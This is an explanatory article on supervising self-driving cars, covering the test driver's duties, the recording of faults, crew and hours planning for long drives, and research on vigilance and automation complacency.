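# Supervising a self-driving car on a long drive: the human monitor's job and the recording of faults

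## What the monitor of a self-driving car has to do

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which software does part or all of the driving. Many such cars still carry a person, called a monitor, who watches the road and the car, takes over when the car makes an error, and makes sure the engineers learn of the error. The monitor of a prototype usually works for the developer, and the monitor of a car sold to the public is the owner, who remains the legal driver while the software steers.

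Monitoring is harder on long drives. A person kept busy by a car that errs every ten minutes would spend hours watching with nothing to correct if the car erred only once a day.

### An hour on the motorway

For example, on an hour's drive in a prototype, the test driver, a trained monitor in the driver's seat, switches the system on after the slip road. A co-driver in the next seat follows the system's displays and takes notes. At 110 km/h the car holds its lane, keeps its distance from the van in front and overtakes two lorries. The test driver does not operate the controls, but watches the road and mirrors, keeps hands close to the wheel, and continually compares what the car does with what a careful driver would do next.

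Three events are worth recording in an hour-long test drive. At minute 12, the car brakes sharply for the shadow of a bridge. Nobody is close behind, and the car speeds up again before the test driver moves. At minute 31, it follows a worn lane marking towards an exit it should pass. No warning sounds, and the test driver steers it back. Near the end, heavy rain sets in, a chime signals the test driver to take the wheel, and the test driver drives the last few minutes.

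A fault is any behaviour of the car or its software that departs from what the developers intended, dangerous or not, so the braking counts although it hurt nobody. The drift towards the exit was a silent fault, one that the system does not detect and so does not warn the monitor about. Steering back was an intervention, which is any act by which the monitor overrides the system's driving. The chime was a takeover request, a signal to resume driving. It was not a fault, because heavy rain lay outside the car's operating limits and the system is meant to hand back control when it reaches them. Operating limits, which engineers call the "operational design domain", are the roads, weather, speeds and times for which the developers designed the car.

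Passengers filmed faults of this sort in June 2025, in the first days of Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, Texas. Fortune (2025) described two of the videos. In one, the car hesitates at an intersection, enters an oncoming lane and then crosses a double yellow line to reach a turning lane. In the other, a car brakes hard after passing stopped police vehicles that were not in its immediate path. The service's cars had a monitor in the front seat at the time.

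### Driver assistance and prototypes

A test driver and the owner of a car with driver assistance both sit behind a wheel that turns by itself, but the makers built their systems to do different jobs. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering association SAE International, is the usual standard for classifying these systems. It sorts automation into levels from 0 to 5, based on the driving task. That task covers steering, braking and accelerating, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling, but not choosing the destination.

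At Level 2, or supervised driver assistance, the software steers and controls the speed, and the driver does the rest of the task, above all the watching. From Level 3 upwards, the software performs the whole driving task while it is on, and the hardware and software together are called an automated driving system. A Level 3 system may still ask a person to take over, but it can keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. A Level 4 system must be able to bring the car to a stable stop without human help, but it still has operating limits, unlike a Level 5 system.

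A finished Level 4 car therefore needs no monitor, but a prototype of one does. SAE International says it is incorrect to classify such a prototype as Level 2 merely because a test driver supervises it, since the level reflects the designers' intent. The level doesn't measure how well the prototype drives today, so a Level 4 test car in its first month on the road may need far closer watching than a Level 2 car on sale to the public.

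SAE International also distinguishes monitoring from being receptive. A person can notice a telephone ringing without having been watching it. The user of a Level 3 system needs only to be receptive, which means noticing and responding to a takeover request or an obvious breakdown such as a burst tyre. A test driver or a Level 2 owner has to monitor the car because a silent fault gives no signal to respond to.

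### The test driver's duties

In 2019 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, a group of developers, published *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight*, a voluntary baseline for people who supervise Level 4 and Level 5 prototypes on public roads. It defines the test driver's "sole responsibility" as the safe operation of the vehicle while the system drives, which consists of anticipating a failure and controlling the vehicle if one occurs.

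When test drivers take control, they brake, steer or accelerate, and from then on they are ordinary drivers. Anticipation happens earlier and is mostly invisible. It depends on knowing what the sensors handle badly, what the latest software changed and what the route contains. A test driver who remembers that an exit has worn markings, and that the system has trouble with worn markings, is already partly prepared when the car gets there. The consortium wants people who are interested in new technology without being naively confident in it, and who expect failure during testing. It also warns that repeated success does not reduce the need for vigilance, which is hard to sustain after several uneventful hours.

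California already had rules for test drivers in 2019 and adopted its present definition of the job in April 2026. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order to Adopt* defines a test driver as a properly licensed person who sits in the driver's seat and is expected to monitor the driving environment and supervise how both the vehicle and the automated driving system perform. The test driver must be able to take physical control at any time and immediately perform the fallback, which is the switch to human driving or to a safe stop.

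The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains why the definition names several things to watch. The environment is what happens around the car. The vehicle's performance is how the steering and brakes respond. The system's performance is how the software reacts to the surroundings and drives the car. Each can go wrong in a different way. A lorry may swerve, a sticking brake may pull the car to the left, or the software may brake for a shadow. The last two can feel much the same to the driver for the first second.

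The two texts mostly agree but differ in emphasis. California's rules specify where the test driver should direct their attention and how quickly they must take control. The consortium puts more weight on what the driver expects beforehand, which California covers in a separate requirement to know the technology's limitations. California also requires the driver to obey traffic law whether the system is on or off, except where safety requires otherwise.

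One clause in the state's rules is looser than the definition. It requires a test driver to have situational awareness *or* to be actively monitoring the vehicle and able to take over at once. Read literally, situational awareness alone would be enough. The definition requires both monitoring and readiness to take over, and only that reading fits the reasons the department gave.

### Who can see, act and answer

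Some people monitor these cars from somewhere other than the test driver's seat, and they have fewer controls, less training or a poorer view than a test driver.

| Position | What the person sees | What the person can do | What the person answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test driver | Road, mirrors, the car's movements | Steer, brake and accelerate at once | Safe operation of the prototype |
| Co-driver | System displays, and the road when free to look up | Warn the test driver, take notes | Notes and reports on the system's status |
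| Passenger-seat monitor | Road ahead, central screen | Stop the car | Preventing a collision; Tesla's wider division of duties was unclear |
| Owner with supervised driver assistance | Road, mirrors, dashboard | Steer, brake and accelerate at once | The vehicle, at all times |
| Remote assistant | Camera pictures and vehicle data, with some delay | Advise the system, give it a new path or goal, order a stop | The advice; the system still does the driving |

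Tesla's robotaxis showed how sitting in the passenger seat limits a monitor's control over the car. At the launch in June 2025, an employee sat there on every ride, and Fortune (2025) found it unclear what influence, if any, that person had over the car. Electrek described the monitor keeping a finger ready on a button that would stop it. Futurism reported that on one early ride, a robotaxi pulled in towards a drop-off point while a delivery truck was reversing into the same spot, and the monitor tapped "Stop In Lane" in time.

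Stopping was the right response there, but it did not help a robotaxi that got stuck leaving a tight car park. According to Futurism, the monitor had to get out, climb into the driver's seat and drive away. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Rollout Is About Looking Good And Little Else* describes another monitor doing the same in the middle of a road, to finish a left turn. A monitor with a stop button can end a dangerous movement but cannot replace it with a better one. Stopping on a motorway may itself be dangerous, and when Tesla extended the service to motorways on 1 September 2025, it moved the monitor to the driver's seat. Electrek also judged the passenger seat less safe, though without much added risk at low speeds. Under California's present rules, a monitor in the passenger seat would not count as a test driver, and a prototype with an empty driver's seat needs a driverless testing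 permit.

Tesla has since taken the monitor out of many of its cars. In August 2026, Bonk (2026) reported only that the Austin fleet appeared to run without one, in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. On 3 September the company announced that its cars had driven more than a million miles with no monitor aboard, up from 380,000 in late July, according to James (2026) in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. Fort Worth became the seventh city with such rides on 2 November, after Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (2026) in *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启*.

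Tesla's private customers have the same controls as a test driver and at least as much responsibility, but usually without the test driver's training or co-driver. Their system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), was still Level 2 in August 2026, and the person at the wheel is responsible for the car at all times (TechSpot, *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips*, 2026). The 95% is one Uber driver's estimate of how much he relies on the system. A camera in the cabin checks whether the person at the wheel is watching the road. Tesla also hopes to sell private buyers a car with no steering wheel by the end of 2026, which would end the owner's job as monitor. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, argues that buyers would be unable to use such a car.

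Once nobody aboard has a role in the driving, any human help comes remotely. In an example from SAE International, a car stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the system to proceed. California requires remote assistants to hold a driving licence and to be able to bring the car to a controlled stop. It sets stricter conditions for remote drivers, who steer and brake in real time.

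Remote assistants respond to events, usually when the system meets something it cannot manage, so a silent fault gives them no reason to look. It is hard for outsiders to establish how often remote staff intervene. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to Tesla, counts five interventions by "teleoperators" in federal crash reports. SAE International avoids "teleoperator" and related terms because people use them inconsistently, and the count alone does not show whether the five people advised or drove.

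Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks, had observers ride in its driverless trucks as a safeguard. Its second-generation trucks can run without them, according to Lockridge's *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (July 2026), which describes a joint rollout with the manufacturer International. *Aurora二代无人驾驶硬件移除安全员加速规模商用* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, adds that two other truck makers, PACCAR and Volvo, had yet to approve running without observers. Whether an observer rides along therefore depends partly on the company that builds the truck.

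Other truck developers are at an earlier stage. Kodiak had completed 93% of its safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and planned to start driverless long-haul work by the end of the year, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). In August, Aurora and Kodiak received California's first permits to test autonomous trucks, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed, according to Popa's *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (2026). Under those rules, a truck developer must complete 500,000 test miles with a test driver, at least 100,000 of them in the state, before it can apply to test without one.

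### Watching the road and recording the fault

California defines testing as driving to assess, demonstrate and validate what the system can do, and a fault that nobody records contributes little to that. SAE International's 2020 guidance for road tests, which adopted the consortium's practice, asks for accurate and consistent reports of unexpected behaviour so that engineers can trace the cause. The consortium also wants every member of a test crew to document concerns, although neither the two duties it lists nor California's definition of a test driver includes writing anything down.

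Watching the road and recording faults both require the test driver's eyes. A useful note on the drift at minute 31 would give the time, the place, the lane, the state of the markings, what the car did and what the test driver did. If that takes ten seconds to write, a car at 110 km/h covers about 300 metres in the meantime. This stretch is riskier than average because the system has just misread the road, the worn marking may continue, and the test driver is either driving by hand or has only just handed control back. Leaving the note until the next stop is safer, but by then the test driver may confuse the lane and the weather with those of two other incidents.

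The consortium has the co-driver take notes so that the test driver is free to watch, and the crew goes through faults and unplanned interventions with the engineers after the trip. This reduces the conflict between watching and recording but doesn't remove it. If the co-driver was reading a display at minute 31 and missed the drift, the test driver has to describe it aloud while supervising the car.

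Automatic recording captures some faults better than others. An intervention can leave a clear trace in the car's data because the monitor turned the wheel or pressed the brake. A fault that the monitor only watched, such as the car driving slowly in the wrong lane, may look like ordinary driving, and software that failed to detect the error cannot flag it. Unless a person marks the moment, the engineers may not know where to look. An owner travelling alone has nobody else to take notes. TechSpot points out that texting at the wheel remains illegal in California even while the software is driving, so typing notes into a phone is not an option there.

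## Planning the trip: training, crew, checks and hours

A developer starts preparing for a long test drive months ahead by selecting and training the test driver. It checks the software, the car and the route in the last day or two before the drive. It also needs to set the working hours in advance, because a tired crew halfway across a country will be tempted to keep going.

The fullest free guidance on these topics is the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's 2019 practice. SAE International adopted it in the industry standard J3018, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020), and at the same time raised J3018 from an information report to a recommended practice. The December 2020 text, which is still the current revision, covers training, workload, route choice, pre-trip checks, monitoring of the test driver, debriefing and incident response.

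### Choosing and training the test driver

The consortium's entry conditions are modest. A candidate needs at least three years' driving experience and no serious moving violation in the past three years, and must pass a drug test, a criminal record check and a basic driving assessment.

Training starts in the classroom and on a closed course, where the trainee drives by hand and practises stopping, evasive manoeuvres and noticing when attention slips. The trainee then drives manually under supervision in the kind of traffic the prototype will drive in, and moves on to the automation only after a written exam and a driving test.

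Instructors then explain what each sensor does, where it is weak, and how to tell whether the system is on. The last matters because if a driver wrongly believes the software is steering, nobody is driving the car. Back on the closed course, the trainee first watches the car handle scripted scenes whose outcome the instructors already know, to learn how it normally drives. The instructors then inject faults by making a component fail or setting up a situation beyond the system's abilities, and the trainee has to notice and take over. They also run the car in a degraded state so that the trainee learns how it behaves when something is wrong. A simulator can replace the exercises most likely to hurt someone.

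After another written test and closed-course assessment, the trainee goes out on public roads with an experienced colleague, sometimes starting as co-driver or observer. The consortium rules out injecting faults on public roads, presumably because a trainee who reacts late would endanger people who never agreed to take part.

On a closed course, trainees know that a fault is coming, probably within minutes, but on a motorway the first fault of the day may not come until the fifth hour. The consortium's answer to this gap in the training is to test trainees' attention at random moments and to bring qualified drivers back to the closed course to practise skills they rarely use on the road.

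How well training protects against inattention is uncertain. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework*, by Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, describes an early programme in which Google employees supervised a self-driving system on motorways after two hours' instruction. By the end, every participant had shown clear inattention. The employees were volunteers from outside the project, so the episode is stronger evidence against a two-hour course than against a thorough one. In *SAE J3018 for operational safety* (2024), the engineer Philip Koopman calls the J3018 standard an excellent starting point but finds it "a bit light" on measuring whether the test driver actually reduces risk. The standard seems to be based on the assumption that a trained driver is an effective one, and Koopman wants developers to check this.

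California makes a training programme compulsory and leaves most of the content to the developer. Under the rules it adopted in 2026, California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the programme must include:

- instruction on the system under test, including time behind the wheel with an experienced driver who teaches its capabilities and limitations;
- defensive driving, with practice in recovering from hazardous situations;
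- instruction that matches the driver's experience with the technical maturity of the system.

The third item matters most for a prototype, because a newcomer supervising early software presumably needs much more teaching than a veteran supervising a mature version. The rules set no minimum number of hours and do not mention injected faults. The developer sends the department an outline of the course and reports any material change within ten business days.

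The state is stricter about who may take the course. A test driver must have held a licence for three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault crash that injured or killed someone. A conviction for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs disqualifies a person for ten years. The developer must also enrol its drivers in a state programme that notifies employers of changes to a driving record, and must immediately remove anyone who no longer qualifies. A planner has to check the roster again shortly before a long trip, because a driver may have become ineligible since the trip was booked.

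Britain has no permit system for trials and relies on guidance and general traffic law. According to the November 2023 edition of the UK government's *Code of Practice*, the law requires a roadworthy vehicle, insurance, and a driver or operator who is "ready, able, and willing" to resume control. Ignoring the rest of the code does not itself break the law, but a court may consider it when deciding who is liable for a crash. The code recommends extensive experience on test tracks and treats practice in passing control between person and car as critical to safety.

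BSI, the British standards body, gives more detail on training in a free companion guide, PAS 1884, *Safety operators in automated vehicle testing and trialling* (2021). Besides the system and its operating limits, BSI wants drivers to learn the particular route, the points at which control will change hands, and the "abort criteria", which are the conditions for ending a test. Setting those criteria beforehand saves the crew from arguing at the roadside about whether the rain is heavy enough to stop.

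### Checks before departure

In the consortium's scheme, a support team first collects everything that has changed since the last trip: notes on software updates, logs of earlier drives, new instructions for drivers, and warnings about roadworks or recurring faults that the latest update does not fix. The team also confirms that new software has passed regression tests, which check whether features that worked in the old version still work in the new one.

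This material yields a list of the system's known limitations. The consortium wants the team to discuss updates and test results before anyone designs the route. The order matters because planners who know that the car misreads worn lane markings can pick a road with fresh paint, or mark the exits where the test driver should be ready to steer. If they don't see the list until they have chosen the route, they can only pass on a warning.

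The crew then walks round the car to check the tyres, windscreen, lights and batteries, and to make sure that every sensor is clean, unscratched and firmly mounted. A loose camera should be taken as seriously as a worn tyre, since it may cause a silent fault. Inside, the crew reads the system's health reports and checks that the papers are on board. In California these include proof of insurance and printed permits for both the car and the test driver. Someone also has to ask whether the crew members have slept and whether they have taken any medicine that could affect their driving.

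The last step is a briefing, held at least once a day, and before every trip if the software or the assignment changes often. An operations manager goes over the updates since that crew's last drive, the known limitations, the route, road conditions and the weather forecast, then explains what to do after a crash and whom to call. On a drive of several days, the crew needs a fresh forecast each day, and someone at base to prepare it, because the first morning's forecast is of little use by the third.

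The UK government advises developers to contact highway authorities as early as possible, because the authorities know of planned roadworks and closures. It also suggests agreeing with the emergency services before the trial on how they will get technical advice about the vehicle. Both are easy to arrange for a trial in one city, but a crew crossing the United States would have to deal with the highway departments of ten or so states.

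Any change to the crew, the vehicle or the trip restarts the pre-trip protocol, because a briefing applies to particular people using a particular version of the software on a particular route. For example, suppose the crew knows that the car drifts at exits with worn markings. If an overnight update fixes the drift but makes the car brake harder for shadows, a test driver who relies on yesterday's briefing will watch for the wrong fault. A relief driver who joins at lunchtime may know about neither fault. A road closure may also divert the car onto a road that nobody has compared with the list of limitations.

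A developer can avoid some of these restarts by freezing the software for the length of the trip. The crew then has to drive with faults that the engineers may already have fixed, but its expectations stay valid from one day to the next, and the faults it records all belong to one version. If an update can't wait, the records must show where on the route the software changed. Under the British code, developers should document the software version running on each car, and California requires them to give the version when they register a test vehicle.

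### One test driver or a crew of two

The consortium recommends at least two people on board during early-stage testing, which it defines as demonstrating a prototype in the conditions it is meant for. The co-driver, who already monitors the displays and takes notes, also talks to the control centre. The company should decide in advance who does what, so that neither person assumes the other is covering a task. Either may still raise a concern about the other's tasks. While the car is moving, they should talk only about its safe operation, and the co-driver should not use a personal phone while the system is driving.

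The main benefit of a co-driver is that the test driver's eyes stay on the road. A co-driver who notices that the system has lost track of a lorry can also give the test driver a second or two of warning before the car does anything odd. However, the company has to pay two people to do what looks like one job, and the arrangement works only if they communicate well. A vague remark at the wrong moment takes the test driver's attention off the road, and a test driver who expects to hear about every problem may watch less carefully.

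The consortium ties its advice to early testing, which is harder to defend. Faults are frequent early on, so there is plenty to record and the test driver easily stays alert. Later there is less to record, but watching becomes harder, as the consortium acknowledges. It suggests that devices that monitor the driver may become more important then. A developer that judges the value of a co-driver by the number of notes taken will remove the co-driver just when the driver is most likely to lose attention. Uber, a member of the consortium, had already gone from two operators to one before its fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

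The UK government instead asks developers to consider having a back-up driver as the second person, who can take control and keep a single driver from becoming exhausted. A note-taker with no driver training would not qualify. PAS 1884 does not explain how the roles of back-up driver and note-taker fit together, because BSI excludes the in-vehicle test engineer's job from the standard's scope. California's requirements for test drivers do not mention a co-driver.

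### Limits on hours

As a baseline, the consortium recommends a 15-minute break for every two hours of automated driving. Companies should adjust the breaks to the difficulty of the roads, the maturity of the system and how much rest the driver has had since the last shift, and drivers should feel free to stop sooner. Each company also needs a written policy that caps the hours a person may work in any 24 hours. The cap must cover supervising the system, driving by hand and working outside the car, so the morning's checks count towards it.

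The consortium offers no daily figure of its own, because it found no "definitive body of research" on shift limits for test drivers. It points to other American transport workers instead:

| Occupation | Limit |
|---|---|
| Airline pilots | 8 or 9 hours of flight time, depending on when duty starts |
| Air traffic controllers | 10 hours of work |
| Drivers carrying passengers | 10 hours of driving |
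| Truck drivers carrying cargo | 11 hours of driving |
| Rail crews | 12 hours in any 24 |

Companies may choose which of these limits to follow, and the lowest and highest differ by four hours a day. Truck drivers steer all day, which gives them some protection against drifting off. Pilots and controllers spend more of their time watching, which is closer to what a test driver does. Setting aside the rail crews' limit, which covers all work, their limits are mostly the lower ones. A cautious planner would start from the pilots' eight hours.

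TRL's *research into drivers hours and working time*, a British review, found that even truckers' hours limits only partially manage the risk from fatigue, and that drivers working under them still report being tired. It suggests adding fatigue management plans and making sure drivers take their breaks. Waymo runs a fatigue management programme for its test drivers. Favaro and colleagues describe twenty countermeasures, including schedules that adapt to the driver's condition. Axios' *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* (2022) adds that Waymo proposes frequent breaks and regular self-assessments before, during and after a shift. Two hours may still be too long a stretch, since attention slips well before that in experiments on fatigue.

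Binding limits on test drivers' hours are rare. California applies the federal and state trucking hours to test drivers of heavy commercial vehicles, but its test-driver requirements set no such limit for ordinary cars. The 2023 British code suggests that developers cap both the daily total and the length of any one trial period, but it gives no figures and refers them to the ordinary rules on drivers' hours. The Department for Transport's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019) records a revision of the code on 24 June 2026 to "simplify and clarify safety driver requirements", so anyone planning a British trial should use the newer wording. The UK government's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) explains that trials with a safety driver remain under the code, although Britain now has a separate scheme for cars without one.

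### Planning a 2,700-mile drive

A drive of 2,700 miles, roughly the width of the United States, takes 45 hours at an assumed average moving speed of 60 mph. This example also assumes that the system drives all the way, the crew stops for 15 minutes after every two hours, and briefings and checks take an hour a day. Meals and refuelling or charging would add more time.

| Plan | Driving per day | Each person at the wheel per day | Length of the day with breaks and checks | Days |
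|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test driver, 8-hour limit | 8 h | 8 h | 9 h 45 min | 6 |
| One test driver, 11-hour limit | 11 h | 11 h | 13 h 15 min | 5 |
| Two who alternate, each acting as co-driver in between | 10 h | 5 h on average | 12 h | 5 |
| Two who alternate, each resting in between | 16 h | 8 h | 18 h 45 min | 3 |

With one test driver and the pilots' limit, the car covers 480 miles a day for five days and 300 on the sixth. The truckers' limit shortens the trip to five days, but after four days of 11 hours' driving, only one hour and 60 miles remain. Almost anyone would be tempted to continue that evening, at the end of a working day of more than 13 hours. The driver also has a reason to hurry or skip a break, because an average of 61.4 mph would finish the trip on the fourth day. A better plan would split the distance into five days of nine hours.

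Adding a second test driver saves less time than one might expect, because if the two swap seats at each stop and the one not at the wheel works as co-driver, both work all day and reach the daily cap together. The third plan uses the rail crews' 12 hours as a cap on all work, and it still takes five days. But each person spends 22.5 hours at the wheel over the whole trip instead of 45, and there is always a co-driver. American law counts short breaks as working time, so the single driver on the 8-hour plan is paid for about 55 hours, and the pair for about 109 between them.

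The trip becomes much shorter only if the second person rests while the first supervises. The car can then move for 16 hours a day and arrive on the third day, but the test driver has to watch the displays and take notes alone, and the nights are barely five hours long. Two people can work together as a full crew or take turns supervising, but a plan can't assume they will do both at once.

In the extreme case, driving round the clock, the 45 hours of driving and 22 breaks would take 50.5 hours, a little over two days. No stint would exceed the two-hour baseline, but neither person would be off duty for more than two and a half hours at a time. In the first 24 hours, the one who started would spend 11.5 hours at the wheel, more than a truck driver is allowed. A break rule therefore also needs a daily cap on hours at the wheel and a minimum period for sleep.

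For a prototype in early testing, the third plan fits the consortium's advice best. The swaps are planned and both people heard the same briefing, so a short handover at each stop should be enough, as long as the person leaving the wheel describes what the car has done in the past two hours. At an average of 50 mph, however, the route takes 54 hours and the pair needs a sixth day.

### What binds a private owner

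Almost none of these rules apply to the owner of a car with supervised driver assistance. The consortium wrote its practice for prototypes, and SAE International excludes Levels 1 and 2 from J3018. The California DMV defines testing as driving by a manufacturer's employees, contractors or designees, so an owner who tries a new software version on the motorway is not testing in the legal sense. The UK government did not write its code for driver assistance either, although it encourages people running trials of such systems to consider whether the guidance is relevant.

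An owner on a private trip has no employer to set a daily limit, and the trucking hours rules do not apply. The owner must still follow ordinary traffic law, supervise the car, and comply with whatever the car enforces through its driver monitoring system. The owner is free to follow any of the four plans in the table, or a fifth in which one person drives until too tired to continue.

An owner can still copy much of the preparation at no cost. It takes a few minutes to clean the cameras and check the tyres, and a few more to read the release notes for the installed software. A timer is enough for the break every two hours, and booking a hotel in advance makes it easier to stop for the night. A companion who shares the driving should hear what the car got wrong that morning before taking over. If new software arrives during the trip, it is safer to wait until the car is home to install it,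 or, if it is installed sooner, to treat the next hour's driving as a first drive with an unfamiliar system.

Other parts of a test driver's preparation aren't available to owners. No engineer briefs them on what failed in last week's tests, and few have practised taking over after an injected fault on a closed course. An owner's first serious fault is likely to happen on a public road, without warning and perhaps after hours of faultless driving.

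## Staying attentive for hours

When a person driving by hand stops paying attention, the car soon drifts towards the line or closes on the lorry ahead, and the driver notices and corrects it. A monitor gets no such signal, because the software holds the lane whether or not anyone is watching. After thinking about something else for half a minute, the monitor looks up at a car that is driving well and may not realise that their attention lapsed.

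Four things can go wrong, often at the same time, and they need different remedies. Vigilance decrement means that a person gets worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch. Passive fatigue is tiredness from having too little to do. Automation complacency means checking a machine less because it has been reliable so far. Loss of awareness of the traffic situation means no longer knowing what nearby vehicles are doing or about to do.

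### Missing rare signals

The difficulties of wartime radar operators prompted the British psychologist Norman Mackworth to measure the vigilance decrement in experiments he published in 1948. He had people watch a blank clock face for two hours while a pointer moved one step a second. At rare, irregular intervals the pointer jumped two steps, and the watcher had to press a key. Watchers missed more of the double jumps in the second half-hour than in the first, and they did no better in the last hour. Anyone paying attention could easily see a double jump, so poor eyesight can't explain the misses.

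Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, found the same pattern in a simulated car. The software drove for 40 minutes while participants watched the road for hazards. They detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018), and they reacted more slowly. They also rated the work as demanding and stressful, so a monitor who seems to be doing nothing may be working hard. In a follow-up, 60 licensed drivers also missed more hazards the longer they rode, according to Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019).

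The real task is probably harder than the simulated one, because an experimenter has to fit enough hazards into 40 minutes to measure a decline, while a test driver may meet one serious fault in a day. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues gave people a detection task while they used Level 2 systems on real roads. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* summarises a comparison of this kind in a Volvo, a Tesla, a Nissan and a Cadillac, in which vigilance fell further with the system on than in manual driving, and by noticeably different amounts in different cars. The design of the system therefore seems to matter as well as the time spent watching.

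Long periods of manual driving also reduce attention. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* used event-related potentials, which are brief electrical responses of the brain to a stimulus, to distinguish two drops in attention. The first began early in automated driving, apparently because the task demanded so little. The second came after prolonged driving, whatever the level of automation. If that is right, taking the wheel for half an hour gives a monitor more to do but no rest from driving.

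### Having too little to do

Motorway driving with a Level 2 system is monotonous and demands very little of the driver. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, call this state cognitive underload and link it to poorer vigilance. One explanation is that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when a task demands little. This is the theory of malleable attentional resources, which Cockram, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply to automated driving in *Small Talk, Big Impact*. If so, a driver on a monotonous motorway has less attention available for a sudden event than the same driver would have in busy traffic.

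The clearest evidence on sleepiness comes from a NASA laboratory study, *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* (Flynn-Evans, Wong and colleagues, 2021), which tested 59 people in three groups. All kept to their usual sleep, about six hours a night on average. Each made two simulated drives of about 48 minutes, one driving manually and one supervising the software with hands on the wheel. The researchers counted slow rolling eye movements, which mark the transition from waking to sleep. In the first group, these averaged 14.5 per drive when supervising and 5.0 when driving manually. In the second group, the averages were 6.9 and 0.8.

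Both groups then took a five-minute reaction test. Lapses (responses slower than half a second) were more than twice as common after supervising, although the first group's result comes from only nine people. Across the three groups, 36% of participants slowed by at least 15 milliseconds, which the researchers compare to the average effect of 0.5 grams of alcohol per litre of blood. The title's word "unmasks" fits because the participants were short of sleep before either drive and steering had kept them awake. The software never handed over control, so the experiment measured sleepiness and slower reactions rather than missed faults.

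Most of these findings come from simulators, where participants are in no physical danger. Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023), in *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving*, put 23 people in a prototype Volkswagen on a test track in Stuttgart and recorded their brain activity. Each person spent 17 minutes driving by hand, 17 supervising the car as a Level 2 system, and 17 riding in it as a Level 3 system that would alert them if it needed help. Participants reported less mental workload at Level 3 than in the other two drives. They also felt sleepier than when driving by hand, by 0.8 points on the nine-point Karolinska Sleepiness Scale. Their brain recordings at Level 3 also showed stronger alpha waves, which increase with drowsiness, and weaker theta waves, which increase with mental effort, than during manual driving.

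Level 2 supervision did not differ from manual driving on any of these measures. That is mildly encouraging for test drivers, who are told to watch constantly, much as Level 2 drivers are. But 17 minutes is short, and 23 people may be too few to reveal a small difference. Flynn-Evans and colleagues cite another test-track experiment, by Kundinger and colleagues, in which sleepiness rose over a 45-minute drive at Level 2.

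### Checking less because the car drives well

A monitor can become complacent while wide awake. Each time they check the road and find nothing wrong, the next check seems less necessary, and in a reliable car this happens thousands of times. According to *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, monitors usually supervise diligently for a fairly short period, then rely too much on the automation.

The Google employees who supervised an early motorway system in 2012 and 2013 grew careless in this way. Favaro and colleagues report careless behaviour in 66% of sessions longer than 30 minutes, compared with 11% of those under 15 minutes. Some people used their phones, and some slept at the wheel for long periods, although all knew that the company was monitoring them. The extra time in longer sessions explains only part of the gap. At a constant risk of 11% per 15 minutes, about 30% of 45-minute sessions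 would include a lapse.

Complacency also grows from week to week. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* followed three groups, 29 people in all, for four weeks in cars with Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system. In the second fortnight, drivers were more likely to be distracted or to have both hands off the wheel with the system on than when driving manually. Two of the groups had become less attentive since the first fortnight, and the third had been inattentive throughout. The cars used technology from 2017, and newer systems monitor the driver differently.

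*A multi-method approach to understanding drivers' experiences and behavior*, published by the AAA Foundation, reports on 30 people new to Level 2 automation who each drove one of five research cars. In the first session, they paid more attention with the system on than when driving by hand. After six to eight weeks of use, their attention with the system on had fallen on the simpler of two motorways. An experiment that tests newcomers once may therefore measure their attention when it is highest.

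Drivers seem to stay more attentive when the automation occasionally reaches its limits. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 45 people make five 25-minute simulated city drives, with a day or two between them. For some participants, the software handled every ordinary situation. For others, it sometimes reached a limit, sounded a takeover request and switched off. Drivers who met these limits had better-calibrated trust, kept watching more closely and intervened better. Both groups also faced silent faults, in which the system failed to respond properly while the display still showed it as active. The researchers called the number of critical responses alarming, even though a camera had monitored the drivers' eyes throughout.

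*Operational Evaluation of a Pre-Production L2 System HMI* (2025) offers more reassuring evidence from public roads. Its 27 drivers covered 354,768 miles over 14 months with a Level 2 system switched on, and they responded readily when it reminded them to pay attention. Their responses show that they were awake and able to look up, but not that they would have seen a hazard without a reminder.

### Losing track of the traffic

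A person who drives by hand keeps track of the surrounding traffic because each decision requires it. Before overtaking, the driver checks the mirror, sees a motorcycle coming up behind and keeps it in mind. When the software decides to overtake, the manoeuvre does not depend on the monitor checking the mirror, and a monitor who skips that check may be watching the road ahead without knowing the motorcycle is there. A monitor who must suddenly take over then needs time to work out where the other vehicles are.

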